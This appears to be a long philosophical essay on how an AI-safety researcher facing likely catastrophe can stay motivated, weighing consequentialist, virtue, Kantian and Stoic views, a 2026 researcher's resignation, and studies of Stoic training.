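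He bases all this on introspection and expects almost nobody to be able to copy it. He calls sanity a skill, but he also says that someone whose brain produces too little of some chemical may be unable to think her way out of the problem and may do better with medication. If the researcher becomes severely depressed, she should see a doctor before she concludes that she lacks willpower. A commenter objected that staying sane requires knowing what to do. One reply was that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of something better can do that instead.

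In 2022, Yudkowsky said that the danger was not primarily a social or political problem and told people not to set their hearts on surviving. By April 2026, in an essay written after the attack on Altman's house, he was arguing that law and treaties are the only way to prevent extinction. He is amazed that politicians may have changed a proposal because of something he told them, and he ends by urging people to save everyone, including Altman. He gives no new estimate of the odds, so the essay doesn't show that he has become optimistic. But if he is right about law and treaties, the researcher might now earn more dignity, by Yudkowsky's measure, by leaving her laboratory to explain the danger to legislators.

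## The case that consequentialists can adopt these motives

If the researcher leaves her laboratory because she could do more good by talking to legislators, she is still trying to prevent the catastrophe, even if her wish to die with dignity is what gets her to make the calls. Utilitarians since at least Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have argued that someone who cares about results should have whatever motives lead to the best results, and that these will often be love, loyalty or self-respect. If they are right, she can borrow much from Aristotle, Kant and even the Stoics without changing her aim.

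### Working for a goal one expects to reach

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby argues from consequences. Ruby thinks that living in the face of doom is a special case of living, and that in either case people try to get as much value as they can. They "harvest" some of it now, in good meals and time with their children, and "sow" the rest for later. Most of the value probably lies in the future, because the future could be so large. Ruby still recommends harvesting some, partly because people who never enjoy themselves get less done, and partly because they may forget what they wanted the future to contain.

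Asking how a good person would live can help someone with this outlook keep going. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. A researcher who puts humanity's chances at 3% would then struggle to work hard. Ruby suspects that many people in this position deceive themselves, saying 3% while feeling something much higher. But the researcher might well have a 70% chance of earning a dignity point, or of behaving this month as a good person would, so she could work hard at either without believing anything false.

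The figure of 70% comes from Ruby's memory of a social media post, so it deserves little weight. Many people spend years on novels and start-ups that usually fail, though many of them probably overrate their chances, which is what Ruby fears. Some people probably do work harder for a goal they expect to reach. For them, the appeal to character solves a problem of motivation without changing the reason for the work.

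### Calm without giving up

A person can also stop craving a good outcome while still calculating how to bring it about. A chess player who is losing may stop feeling desperate and still look for the best move. People play hard at some video games, and enjoy them, even though they know the attackers will grow stronger until they overwhelm every player. But these players can see how long they lasted. The researcher may go for years without any such sign of progress, so she may find it harder to combine calm with effort.

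Ruby makes a similar distinction with ideas from acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy. A person accepts her fear and grief, but not the situation that causes them ("reality sucks, let's change it"). Ruby thinks that people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that desperately wishing to escape one makes them less effective. Ruby allows relief that comes from improving the world or correcting a mistaken belief, but not relief that comes from believing something false or refusing to look at the situation. Unlike an ancient Stoic, Ruby would have the researcher keep her belief that extinction is bad and her distress at it while she gets on with her work.

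For a consequentialist, calm is valuable only as a means. A mother's fury at companies that endanger her children may impress a legislator more than composure would, and in that case a consequentialist would see no reason for her to stay calm.

### Motives that must pass a test

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton explains how someone can be committed to good results without thinking about them all the time. He describes a model husband, John, who says he takes special care of his wife because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. She might be hurt to hear this. Another husband, Juan, says he looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better for having such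 marriages in it, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. He adds that one can't always put family first.

Railton would call Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*, someone who is committed to leading the life that does the most good but has no special attachment to reasoning about consequences. Most of the time Juan doesn't act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. His motives have to pass this test. He can pass it without thinking about it, because it concerns what he would do if the facts changed.

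Railton's simplest example is a tennis player who plays badly because he is obsessed with winning. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He comes to love tennis for its own sake and plays better, but he would have dropped the new approach if his play hadn't improved. William Irvine also told tennis players to stop aiming at victory, but he wanted to spare them disappointment, while Railton's player changes his focus to win more often. The researcher could learn to take pride in careful work for either reason. If she does so for the same reason as Railton's player, she keeps her original aim and will give up the pride if it stops serving that aim.

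The test applies to a person's motives over the long run, not to each act. Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week Linda is low, and Juan makes an extra trip, although the fare could have helped to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that the trip was wrong by consequentialist standards, since Juan could have done more good by staying at home. But if Juan were the kind of person who would have stayed at home, he would be less devoted to Linda and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and he might do less good over his whole life. Similarly, the researcher might keep a promise to see a student through a mediocre project even though she could do slightly more good elsewhere, because people who break such promises soon find that nobody relies on them.

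Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue against Railton that the problem lies in the condition itself as well as in what the person thinks about from day to day. A friend who would end the friendship once it stopped serving the general good does not seem to be much of a friend. This is a strong objection to applying Railton's test to marriages but a weak one to applying it to research, because a researcher who is ready to abandon a method that doesn't work betrays nobody, and her colleagues should be glad that she is ready to do so.

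She may not need a separate set of motives. *The Alienation Objection*, an article on Utilitarianism.net, describes a strategy on which concern for particular people is part of a utilitarian's concern for the good. A researcher who wants her son and her neighbours to live already wants part of what she would want if she cared about everyone equally. Pessimism is also fairly unlikely to weaken such motives. Railton remarks in a footnote that posterity may figure in people's thinking in ways they seldom put into words, and that some would find everything pointless if humanity were about to destroy itself. Someone who works for her reputation in a hundred years may lose heart when she stops expecting anyone to be alive then, but a researcher who works for her son has less reason to, because he is alive now.

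### Consequentialists with other motives

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes *pure do-gooders*, people who always try to make outcomes as good as possible. He thinks a world of pure do-gooders would probably be worse than one in which people had certain other motives, even if the do-gooders always chose the best act open to them. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also be prone to deceive themselves. Someone who wants a man dead can easily come to believe that the man's death would be for the best, so it is better for people to be strongly disposed not to kill, even when they think killing would do some good.

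If this is right, consequentialism implies that people should not all be pure do-gooders. Parfit denies that this makes the theory self-refuting, because the objection to pure do-gooders' motives is that they have bad results, which is itself a consequentialist objection. Similarly, a doctor who wants an insomniac to sleep may tell the patient to stop trying to fall asleep.

Results might even be better if people stopped believing in consequentialism. Parfit calls a moral theory *self-effacing* if it implies that people should believe some other theory. He doubts that consequentialism is more than partly self-effacing. His reason is that if everyone adopted some improved version of ordinary morality and forgot why, "the cord is cut" between their morality and its purpose. They would see no reason to revise it, even if belief in it later began to make a nuclear war more likely. As a precaution,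 Parfit suggests that a few people should continue to believe in consequentialism and keep evidence of what happened.

The researcher can take the same precaution herself. Pride or a sense of duty can get her to her desk on an ordinary day. She can also write down why she chose to rely on these motives and what would show that they had stopped helping, then give a copy to a friend.

A consequentialist can train herself to keep promises without weighing each one, and she can learn something of Epictetus's composure in a storm. But she can't adopt everything in these traditions this way. If she came to believe, as the ancient Stoics did, that human survival makes no difference to how well anyone's life goes, she would lose her original reason for asking whether her motives help people survive.

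A good motive also doesn't make everything she does from it right. In Parfit's example, Clare benefits her child out of love when she could have given a stranger a much larger benefit. On his account, a consequentialist should call this act wrong but not blame Clare, since it would be worse if she lost her love for her child. Even if perseverance is the best motive the researcher can have, it may sometimes keep her working on a failed experiment for an extra month that achieves nothing, though she need not reproach herself for it.

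The researcher also cannot assume that ordinary motives are best for her just because a world of pure do-gooders would go badly. Parfit points out that very few people are pure do-gooders, so the outcome might be better if a few more were. She belongs to a small field that works on a danger most people ignore, so she could be one of those few. She can find out only by looking at how she works and at what happens to her work when she thinks only about the odds.

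### Acting when others may not

Many causes that are probably lost depend on thousands of people, none of whom can see that they make any difference. *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists* (Jamieson 2007) discusses this problem for global environmental change. A driver's emissions have no visible effect on the climate, and she doesn't know whether other drivers will cut theirs. If she waits to see what they do, or works out what her own restraint would achieve, she will probably conclude that it is pointless, and so will everyone else.

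Jamieson argues that in such a case a utilitarian will do the most good by making her behaviour generally independent of what others do, and that she needs virtues to do this. He understands virtues as "non-calculative generators of behavior", although people who have them can still deliberate. He thinks she is still a utilitarian, since utilitarianism implies that people should "lie, cheat, steal, even appropriate Aristotle" when that has the best results. It also implies that they should calculate act by act when that works better.

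Uncoupling can keep a field together through a bad year. Suppose that a hundred people work on AI safety, and each will stay only if she expects at least sixty of the others to stay. After a discouraging year, they all expect only fifty to stay, so all hundred leave, although all would have stayed if they had expected one another to. If seventy of them would stay whatever the others did, the field would survive, and the other thirty would soon have reason to return. Keeping the field together is worthwhile only if its work can help.

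The lesson from climate change applies only partly to AI safety. The driver can know that she should emit less without knowing what other people are doing, but the researcher needs to know, because she can add less to a project that twenty teams are already pursuing than to one that everybody has neglected. She should therefore ignore other people's apathy when she decides whether to contribute, but study their plans closely when she decides what to contribute. Jamieson's argument better fits acts of restraint, such as an engineer's refusal to build a dangerous system. The engineer is in much the same position as the driver, because she too can always tell herself that someone else will do it.

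The philosopher James Griffin objects that a utilitarian still has to calculate, since she must work out which traits do the most good before she can cultivate them. Jamieson replies in a note that any theory that takes both character and consequences seriously faces this problem to some extent. It is at least a smaller problem than having to assess every act, because a utilitarian can assess a trait every few years.

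Jamieson also concedes that vices such as greed may motivate people as effectively as virtues do. Aristotle would have objected, but a consequentialist has to accept this. If the researcher works hardest when she is trying to embarrass a rival, she has some reason to think about the rival.

### Choosing virtues by their results

Schubert and Caviola (2023), in *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*, propose that a utilitarian should cultivate the traits that would greatly increase the good she does and that she can realistically acquire. They reject extreme altruism by this standard. They compare a duty to give away nearly everything to a 100% marginal tax, which leaves a person little reason to earn, and they add that such a duty leads to burnout and puts other people off.

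Schubert and Caviola also think that great personal sacrifice achieves less than it seems to. Someone who gives away 90% of her income instead of 10% does nine times as much good, but they cite studies that find the best charities are at least a hundred times as effective as the typical one. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safety. Still, a researcher who goes from forty hours a week to sixty would get only 50% more done even if she never got tired, and choosing a better project might easily add more.

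Schubert and Caviola's six virtues include determination and truth-seeking. Determination alone might lead someone to spend ten years on a hopeless method, but they take it to include actively searching for the best opportunities and refusing to drift along with something merely good enough. A determined researcher in this sense may change her project every year. Truth-seeking, which includes resisting beliefs one would like to hold, helps her notice when a change is needed.

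Schubert and Caviola urge people to stay motivated over the long term, because those who choose a career for its effects can usually expect to do the most good several decades later. This part of their advice doesn't fit a consequentialist who expects a catastrophe within ten years as well, because she can't count on those decades and has more reason to work hard now. But there is a limit to how hard she should work, since she could burn out in a year or two.

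Their evidence that people can acquire these virtues comes largely from the effective altruism community, whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. Members chose to join a group that admires these virtues, so their example shows that some people can live this way, but not that an exhausted pessimist could learn to.

### How much virtue is worth

Consequentialists don't have to conclude that the researcher's courage was worth nothing if it made no difference. That would follow if character mattered only for its results, but *What Even Consequentialists Should Say About the Virtues* (2007) argues that a trait can count as a virtue either because it has good effects or because it is good in itself. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Thomas Hurka had already tried to say how good virtue is.

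Hurka holds that some things, such as pleasure and knowledge, are good in themselves, and that loving them for their own sake is also good in itself. Loving a good means wanting it, pursuing it and being pleased when it exists. Hating an evil, such as someone else's pain, is good in the same way. For Hurka, virtue consists of these attitudes. Since pursuing a good has value even if one fails to get it, the researcher's efforts for other people's survival would have some value even if everybody died, and a consequentialist can include that value in the total.

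But Hurka thinks that loving a good thing is always less good than the thing itself, and that hating an evil is less good than the evil is bad. Compassion for a man with toothache is good, but not good enough to justify leaving the tooth untreated so that the compassion can continue. Likewise, devotion to humanity's survival is worth less than the survival itself, whereas a Stoic would have ranked the devotion higher.

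This ranking doesn't settle the researcher's choices by itself, because she is weighing her own virtue against small changes in humanity's odds of survival, not against its certain survival. Suppose one project would call for more courage, while another would add 0.001 percentage points more to humanity's chances. That difference is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, and it is hard to believe that one person's courage could be worth as much. If the second project's advantage were only one in a trillion, the difference would be less than a hundredth of a life, and she could reasonably choose the project that calls for more courage.

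Hurka also holds that people should divide their love among good things roughly in proportion to how good those things are. He would therefore count it as a fault in a researcher's character if she cared more about being brave than about whether people lived. So the fact that virtue is good gives her no reason to put it first.

### Useful effort and regular checks

These new motives help the researcher only if they lead her to do more *useful* work, not just more work or the same work in better spirits. Suppose that pride in never giving up lets her do 20% more work each year. If it also makes her spend one otherwise useful year in five on dead projects, her useful output falls to 1.2 × 0.8, or 96% of what it was. She will probably notice that she is working longer hours before she notices that she has wasted years.

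The researcher also has to keep checking whether these motives are helping, even though they tend to work best when she isn't examining them. Railton's tennis player would play badly again if he kept wondering whether his love of the game was improving his results, but he can look at his scores after a match. The researcher won't learn whether she helped to prevent a catastrophe until it has happened or clearly isn't going to, and perhaps not even then. In the meantime, she has to rely on earlier signs, such as whether anyone has used her results or whether a colleague with nothing at stake would start the same project today.

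Fixing the dates of these reviews in advance, perhaps twice a year, would help keep her from brooding on the question every night or waiting until she feels like asking it. Railton admits that nobody can be sure of passing his test and that a person can only try. But trying includes being willing to act on the answer. If she held the reviews but would have carried on whatever she found, then by Railton's test she would no longer be working to prevent the catastrophe, even if she believed she was.

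## Where these motives would change what people do

Pride or duty has replaced the researcher's aim if she would go on working in the same way after learning that her work does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, or makes it more likely. She may have been proud of her research for years, but if she stops the research as soon as she learns that it can't help, the pride was only making the work easier. Railton applies a similar test to a consequentialist's motives.

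She doesn't have to drop everything at once. She might finish the term because she promised her students, or go on proving theorems at weekends because she likes them. But she does have to look for something that would help, and do it if she finds it. Her reaction to learning that her work does harm would be a clearer sign of what she wants, because people carry on with useless work out of habit or for the salary, but nobody who wants above all to prevent a catastrophe would knowingly make it more likely.

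Replacement can also be partial. If she cares about both survival and admiration, what matters is how much of one she would give up for the other. People are poor at predicting how they would take bad news, so how she has reacted to it before is better evidence than how she thinks she would react. If her last method failed in March and she was still defending it in November, she has some reason to worry.

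### Two projects

Suppose the researcher has two offers. She can continue her theoretical work on deception in AI systems, which her colleagues admire and which would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. Or she can draft technical rules in a government office, where the work is dull and nobody will know her name, but which would raise that chance by 0.03 percentage points. No one could really measure such differences, but with eight billion people alive, the theory would save 800,000 lives in expectation and the policy work 2.4 million.

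If she wants the best result, she takes the policy job, unless she would do it far worse than the estimate assumes. Boredom alone probably wouldn't change the answer. If both figures describe nine years of steady work, three years of policy work achieve as much as nine years of theory, so she could quit the policy job after four years and still have done more good.

If she wants to act as a good person would, she will usually take the same job. A good person cares about the people in danger, and colleagues' admiration is a poor reason to help fewer people. She might refuse if the job required her to flatter ministers or mislead the public. She would choose differently if she wanted to be known as a deep thinker, but that is vanity, which Aristotle counted as a vice.

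Someone who asks only what she owes may be free to choose either. Kant's duty to help others is an imperfect one, so she could stay with the theory in good conscience, even though the expected result is 1.6 million fewer lives saved. She might even be obliged to stay for a while, for example if a donor has already paid for the next year of that work. This is where the motives differ most in the example, because duty permits her to work on the theory without recommending it.

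If she wants to have done her best, her choice depends on what she is trying to do her best at. Duncan Sabien includes humanity's survival among the values he chooses by, so he would presumably take the policy job. But a person who mainly wants to look back and say she did her best has some reason to prefer work where her best is easy to recognise. She can finish a proof alone and check it, whereas a regulation may fail in committee for reasons she never learns.

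The facts may also change after she has chosen. The four motives then agree more often than they differ:

| What she learns | If she wants the best result | If she wants to act as a good person would | If she wants to do what she owes | If she wants to have done her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her work speeds up dangerous AI | Stop, unless it still helps on balance | Stop | Stop, and warn people | Stop, if "best" means best for survival |
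| A colleague could do the job better | Step aside if the two of them would then achieve more | Step aside, and be glad | Step aside, unless she promised to do it herself | Perhaps keep the job |
| She is exhausted | Rest, if she will get more done later | Rest | Rest, because she can't owe what she can't do | Rest, because her best is now less |
| The cause looks less lost | Work out again where she is most useful | Look again, with more hope | Look again, since she may owe more | Look again, since a different project may now be best |

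Research that speeds up dangerous AI is a harder case when it also protects people. A method for detecting deception might add 0.03 points to the chance of survival but take away 0.01 by helping companies train stronger models. Someone who wants the best result would continue, while someone with a strict duty not to endanger others might stop. The usual objection to harming some people in order to protect others is weaker here, because they are the same people and each is 0.02 points more likely to survive. But none of them agreed to the risk, and the researcher who estimated it also wants to publish the paper. If she stops, she can fairly say that she did her best last year with what she knew then, but she couldn't say the same next year if she carried on, because she now knows the risk.

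When a colleague would be better at the job, whether the researcher should take it depends on what the colleague is doing now. Suppose the colleague would add 0.04 points in the government office, while the researcher would add 0.03 there or 0.01 by returning to theory. If the colleague's present work adds nothing, the two of them achieve 0.05 when the colleague takes the post and 0.03 when the researcher does. If the colleague's present work already adds 0.03, they achieve 0.06 when the researcher takes the post and 0.05 when the colleague does, even though the researcher is worse at the job. In the first case she ought to step aside. A person who only wants humanity to survive would have nothing to regret, so any disappointment she feels suggests that she wants something else as well. Most people would be a little disappointed, which is harmless as long as they step aside anyway.

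When someone is exhausted, her motive changes what she does only if time is short. If she is working at 70% of her usual rate and three months off would restore her, she will get 21 months' worth of work done in the next two years by resting and about 17 by carrying on. If the catastrophe were four months away, she would get one month's worth done by resting and nearly three by carrying on. Someone who cared only about results might then keep going until she collapsed. With the other motives, she could stop and go home to her children. In *A Way To Be Okay*, Sabien says that he sometimes relaxes as if he has done what he can and the rest is out of his hands, and he doesn't regard this as letting anyone down.

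Good news may reveal more about her than bad news does. Suppose governments unexpectedly agree on a treaty, and her estimate of humanity's chances rises from 3% to 40%. If her policy work shifts the log odds by as much as before, it now adds about 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.03. Or it might add almost nothing, if a hundred lawyers have just started doing the same work. Either way, she should be delighted. Someone whose self-respect depends on fighting a losing battle may resent the treaty and go looking for flaws in it. It probably has flaws, and somebody should look for them, but she should ask whether she would have examined bad news as hard.

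### Caring about one's own virtue

*Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams collected in *Moral Luck* (1981), examines the suspicion that some people care too much about their own goodness. In one of his examples, someone invites a man to kill one person and tells him that if he refuses, somebody else will shoot that person and several more. A critic might say that a man who refuses is letting more people die to keep his own hands clean. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence and asks what would make it true.

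Williams thinks a charge of self-indulgence has to be about motives. A man who dies bravely in a misguided cause may be rash or foolish, but he isn't self-indulgent, partly because he has lost his own life. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent, though, if he puts the general good first and abandons someone who depends on him because he likes to think of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. He cares about "not so much other people, as himself caring about other people". Williams compares a man who acts out of his great love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image as a great Tristan.

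Williams says that this misdirected concern changes what people do, as the researcher's two offers show. The dull job has an obvious attraction if she is thinking about the people in danger, but if she is thinking about her own dedication, she may notice that sacrificing everything for a difficult theory would express it better.

Williams would not object to Ruby's question about how a good person lives in such times. He thinks a man who asks what a generous man would do, and then does it, is deliberating oddly but not self-indulgently, because he is thinking about an imaginary generous person and not admiring himself. Sabien's thought that he is the type of person who does what he can comes closer to self-indulgence. But Sabien uses it to stay calm, and Williams allows that for some virtues, perhaps including courage, thinking about one's own character may strengthen the original motive.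 Telling herself "I don't give up easily" could get the researcher through a bad morning, but it becomes self-indulgent when she starts choosing her project on that basis.

Williams did not side with the critic who makes this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work is about how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. In the essay on self-indulgence, he defends integrity by denying that it is a motive. A person of integrity acts from the motives that are most deeply his own, and these concern things other than integrity, such as his patients or his country. One cannot teach integrity directly, but can only bring a person up to care about something and to have the strength to live accordingly.

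He gives a similar account of people who say that even if others will do evil, it will not come about through them. Those words don't express any particular motive. The speaker may be afraid of contamination, too proud to let anyone push him into the act, or horrified by what it would do to the victim. So if the researcher says she is leaving a company to preserve her integrity, she hasn't given her reason until she says what she cares about so much that she can't stay.

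### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, did say why he left. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the opening, in which Coxon writes that neither company is acting responsibly and that both are "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) includes further extracts. In these, Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they have to win the race because nobody else will act responsibly. He also says that a remedy may require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

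In these passages he describes a danger and suggests what might be done about it, without appealing to his own integrity, so his stated reasons are mostly about effects. He was also not protesting against a particular broken promise. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

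Coxon also told Mills that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. By Williams's reasoning, giving up the equity is some evidence against self-indulgence, though not proof, because a man can make a sacrifice and admire himself for it. As Coxon pointed out, it also made him a more credible witness, since he no longer gained from a high valuation of Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI. Leaving before the equity vested would have made sense whether he wanted a clear conscience or a large audience.

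Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, who puts the figure at 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe how public attention to AI risk surged, then grew further when company chiefs called for a slowdown. But Coxon could hardly have counted on this when he resigned, since the earlier cases gave him reason to expect a few million views at most.

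Some colleagues who agreed with Coxon stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread so far because people still inside the companies confirmed it, which would mean that its reach depended on their staying as well as on his resignation.

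Nobody can tell from these choices who cared more about the outcome. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, so when he left, the company lost work that he thought dangerous, whereas if Hubinger left, it would lose work on making models safe. Two people who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe could therefore make opposite choices. So could two people who wanted only to dissociate themselves from wrongdoing, as Hill's protesters do, if they disagreed about whether safety work makes someone part of the wrong. To learn whether a motive had replaced the aim of preventing a catastrophe, one would have to know what each person would have done if nobody had been listening, or if staying had plainly done more good. Public statements seldom include that information, and the people who make them may not know it themselves.

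### The knight and the princess

Philosophers have also worried about people who act well but whose motives differ from their values. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that people should be moved by what they value and should value what moves them, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible. In his best-known example, a hospital patient thanks a friend for visiting, then slowly realises that the friend meant it literally when he said he had come out of duty. The friend did the right thing, but the visit lacks the affection that would have made it worth having.

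If the researcher works out of pride, nobody will be hurt to discover it. Over the years, though, she may become uncomfortable that her motive differs from her reasons for thinking the work matters. She could resolve this by coming to care more vividly about the people she is trying to protect, or by coming to believe that what motivates her is what matters. In the second case, she might start out using her love of elegant theory to get herself to work and end up thinking that elegant theory was the point, without ever deciding to change her aim.

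Logan Strohl, who is married to Sabien, had a related worry about his essay. In a comment, Strohl was glad that Sabien was okay but said the essay read as "pretty self deceptive", while granting that this reading might be shallow. Strohl was most suspicious of Sabien's advice that people can choose their victory conditions, which reminded Strohl of a story from *Fear and Trembling* (1843) by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard.

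In Kierkegaard's story, a young man loves a princess he cannot marry. Sensible people tell him that his love is foolish and that the rich brewer's widow would be just as good a match. A man who takes their advice stops wanting the princess. The *knight of infinite resignation* gives up all hope of marrying her but still loves her. The *knight of faith* also gives her up, but believes he will have her because with God everything is possible. Strohl asked whether changing one's victory condition amounts to marrying the widow.

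Sabien replied that he found the first man's choice as repellent as Strohl did, and called it "the opposite of Aliveness". He said that he values things by how good they are, and considers whether he can get them only when he decides what to work on. He would love, for example, to have his twelve-year-old body back, with unbreakable bones and telekinesis. Like Strohl, he wanted to be able to believe that he is doomed when he is, because a person who can't bear that belief will resist noticing a danger that could still be prevented.

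If Sabien is right about himself, he can measure his success by his efforts and still want humanity to survive. Similarly, a woman whose mother has dementia may judge her own day by whether she was patient, since nothing she does will bring her mother's memory back. She still wants her mother to recover, and if a cure appeared, she would be at the clinic the next morning. By contrast, the man who married the widow would feel nothing, or only embarrassment, on hearing that the princess was free.

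The postscript to *A Way To Be Okay* is less reassuring. In it, Sabien distinguishes values from deeper *meta-values*, and says that when one concrete way of satisfying a meta-value turns out to be impossible, he looks for another. This is often wise. A couple who can't have children may adopt, and love the child no less. But if the young man's deeper value was to be married, marrying the widow satisfies it. Sabien could answer that the young man wanted to marry someone he loved, and he doesn't love the widow. That is a good answer, but it makes the result depend heavily on how a person describes the deeper value. The researcher could satisfy a deeper value of being useful by running a good bakery, but nothing else will do if her deeper value is that the people alive today should go on living.

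She is also more like a suitor with a 3% chance than like the knight. The suitor may judge himself by whether his letters were honest and well written, but he should keep sending them and find out whether the princess reads them.

### If results were never the standard

A virtue ethicist might reply that replacement is a loss only if results were the right standard. On this view, a researcher who stops judging her life by humanity's odds and starts judging it by how she lives has corrected a mistake.

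Williams offers some support for this at the end of his essay. A utilitarian may want the world to contain generous, affectionate and resolute people because they do so much good. But they can't set aside their characters whenever a calculation goes against them, so their acts will sometimes fail to produce the most good. Parfit would say that such an act is wrong but that the person is not to blame for it. Williams asks what the word "wrong" adds, since the person deliberated as someone of that character does, it is good that they have that character, and nobody wants to bring people up to deliberate differently. The utilitarian has to say that we should want people who will sometimes give the wrong answer when they ask what is right.

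This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a good person's motives must match the calculation every time. It is a much weaker defence of a researcher who carries on with a useless project. If a woman enjoys being generous and so keeps posting parcels that she knows never arrive, she has a fault by the virtue ethicist's own standard, close to the one Williams described.

The reply works better for things a good person refuses to do. Suppose the government will adopt the researcher's rules only if she frightens the ministers with an experimental result she knows is false. The lie would add 0.03 points to humanity's chances, and the best honest argument she can think of would add 0.01. A consequentialist could oppose the lie on Yudkowsky's grounds that it would damage trust and that she is probably overconfident about the 0.03. An honest person would refuse to lie even if neither worry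 applied.

Her refusal limits the means she will use to pursue her aim, but honesty has not replaced that aim. She still wants the ministers to act, so she looks for a true result that will frighten them. By accepting this limit, she may be giving up as many as 1.6 million lives in expectation, and consequentialists and everyone else disagree about whether she is right to do so.

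## Evidence on what Stoic practice does to people

If the researcher adopts a Stoic attitude to help her keep working, it matters whether it does help. Sabien reports that it works for him, but people who write essays recommending an attitude are mostly those it suits. A few psychologists have tested short courses in Stoic philosophy on larger groups. The participants usually felt better afterwards, at least for some weeks, but none of the studies measured whether they did more useful work.

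### Courses in Stoic philosophy

MacLellan's *Investigating the Impact of Stoicism For Those At Risk of Anxiety* describes an experiment that he and a colleague published in 2021. They randomly assigned 45 people who worried a lot to three groups. One group did Stoic training, another combined it with a demanding memory exercise, and a control group did an easy memory exercise. In each of eight sessions, the Stoic trainees read ancient texts, traced how they had come to make unhelpful judgments, predicted the day's difficulties and reviewed what they had done well or badly.

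Rumination, the habit of dwelling on sad or hopeless thoughts, fell by 18% in one Stoic group and 13% in the other compared with the control group. The Stoic trainees' self-efficacy, their confidence that they could carry out their plans, rose by 15%. The training had no significant effect on anxiety or control of attention. Groups of about fifteen are too small to support firm conclusions, and MacLellan admits that participants' engagement was uneven. When a therapist asked him whether Stoicism offered anything beyond cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment for anxiety, he replied that it was too early to say that it did.

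The researcher would probably be glad to brood less. But she also has to weigh poor odds when she chooses a project, and the experiment did not test whether people who brood less still weigh them well.

Brown, MacLellan and colleagues (2022), in *Can stoic training develop medical student empathy and resilience?*, gave similar exercises to 24 British medical students for twelve days. Average resilience rose from 3.2 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and empathy rose from 99 to 122 out of 140. The study had no control group, and it took place during the first months of the Covid pandemic, when the students' scores might have changed anyway. Students whose attitudes became more Stoic did not gain significantly more resilience or empathy than the others. A study this small could easily have missed a real link, but the benefit may also have come from reflecting for twenty minutes a day, whether or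 not the reflection was Stoic.

The interviews bear more directly on whether the practice is useful. Two months after the course, one student said that thinking beforehand about what might go wrong let them change approach quickly at the hospital. A researcher whose method may fail needs the same skill. But this is one volunteer's recollection, given to members of the team that designed the course.

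Far more people have taken Stoic Week, a seven-day online course run by the Modern Stoicism organisation. LeBon's *Stoic Week 2019 Report Part 3* reports that participants' life satisfaction rose by 11.5% and their negative emotions fell by 17%. *Stoic Week 2020 Results* (LeBon and Lopez, 2021) reports a 13% rise and a 19% fall for the following year. But in 2019 only 416 of the 1,725 people who started completed the final questionnaires. If the rest did not change, the average rise in life satisfaction among everyone who started was under 3%. There was no control group that year either, and people who sign up in a bad week may feel better by the next one even without the course.

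LeBon replies to sceptics that participants became more Stoic as well as happier, since all 60 items on a questionnaire about Stoic attitudes moved in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who has just spent a week on Stoicism knows which answers a Stoic would give. The questionnaire also counts worrying less about the future as a Stoic attitude, so it partly measures the well-being that Stoic attitudes are supposed to explain.

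Some individual answers bear on whether Stoicism makes people care less about others. On a seven-point scale, commitment to helping humanity rose from 5.6 to 5.9, and participants' belief that they take constructive action in good time rose from 5.1 to 5.5. These changes are small and self-reported, but they give no sign that participants had lost interest in the world. Agreement that the universe is benevolent in its overall plan also rose, from 4.2 to 4.6. This matters to the researcher, who wants to become calmer without coming to believe that a catastrophe would be for the best.

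The largest change was on an item about worrying over problems one can do nothing more about. People who worry less are better off if they have judged correctly that nothing more can be done, but the questionnaire did not measure whether they had.

*The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy* (Boostani, Momeni and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with people who had better reasons to be afraid. Researchers randomly assigned 54 dialysis patients in Birjand, Iran, to Stoic teaching or a control group. For eight weeks, patients in the first group listened to a weekly 20-minute podcast and discussed it individually with a researcher. The control group received the podcasts only after the study.

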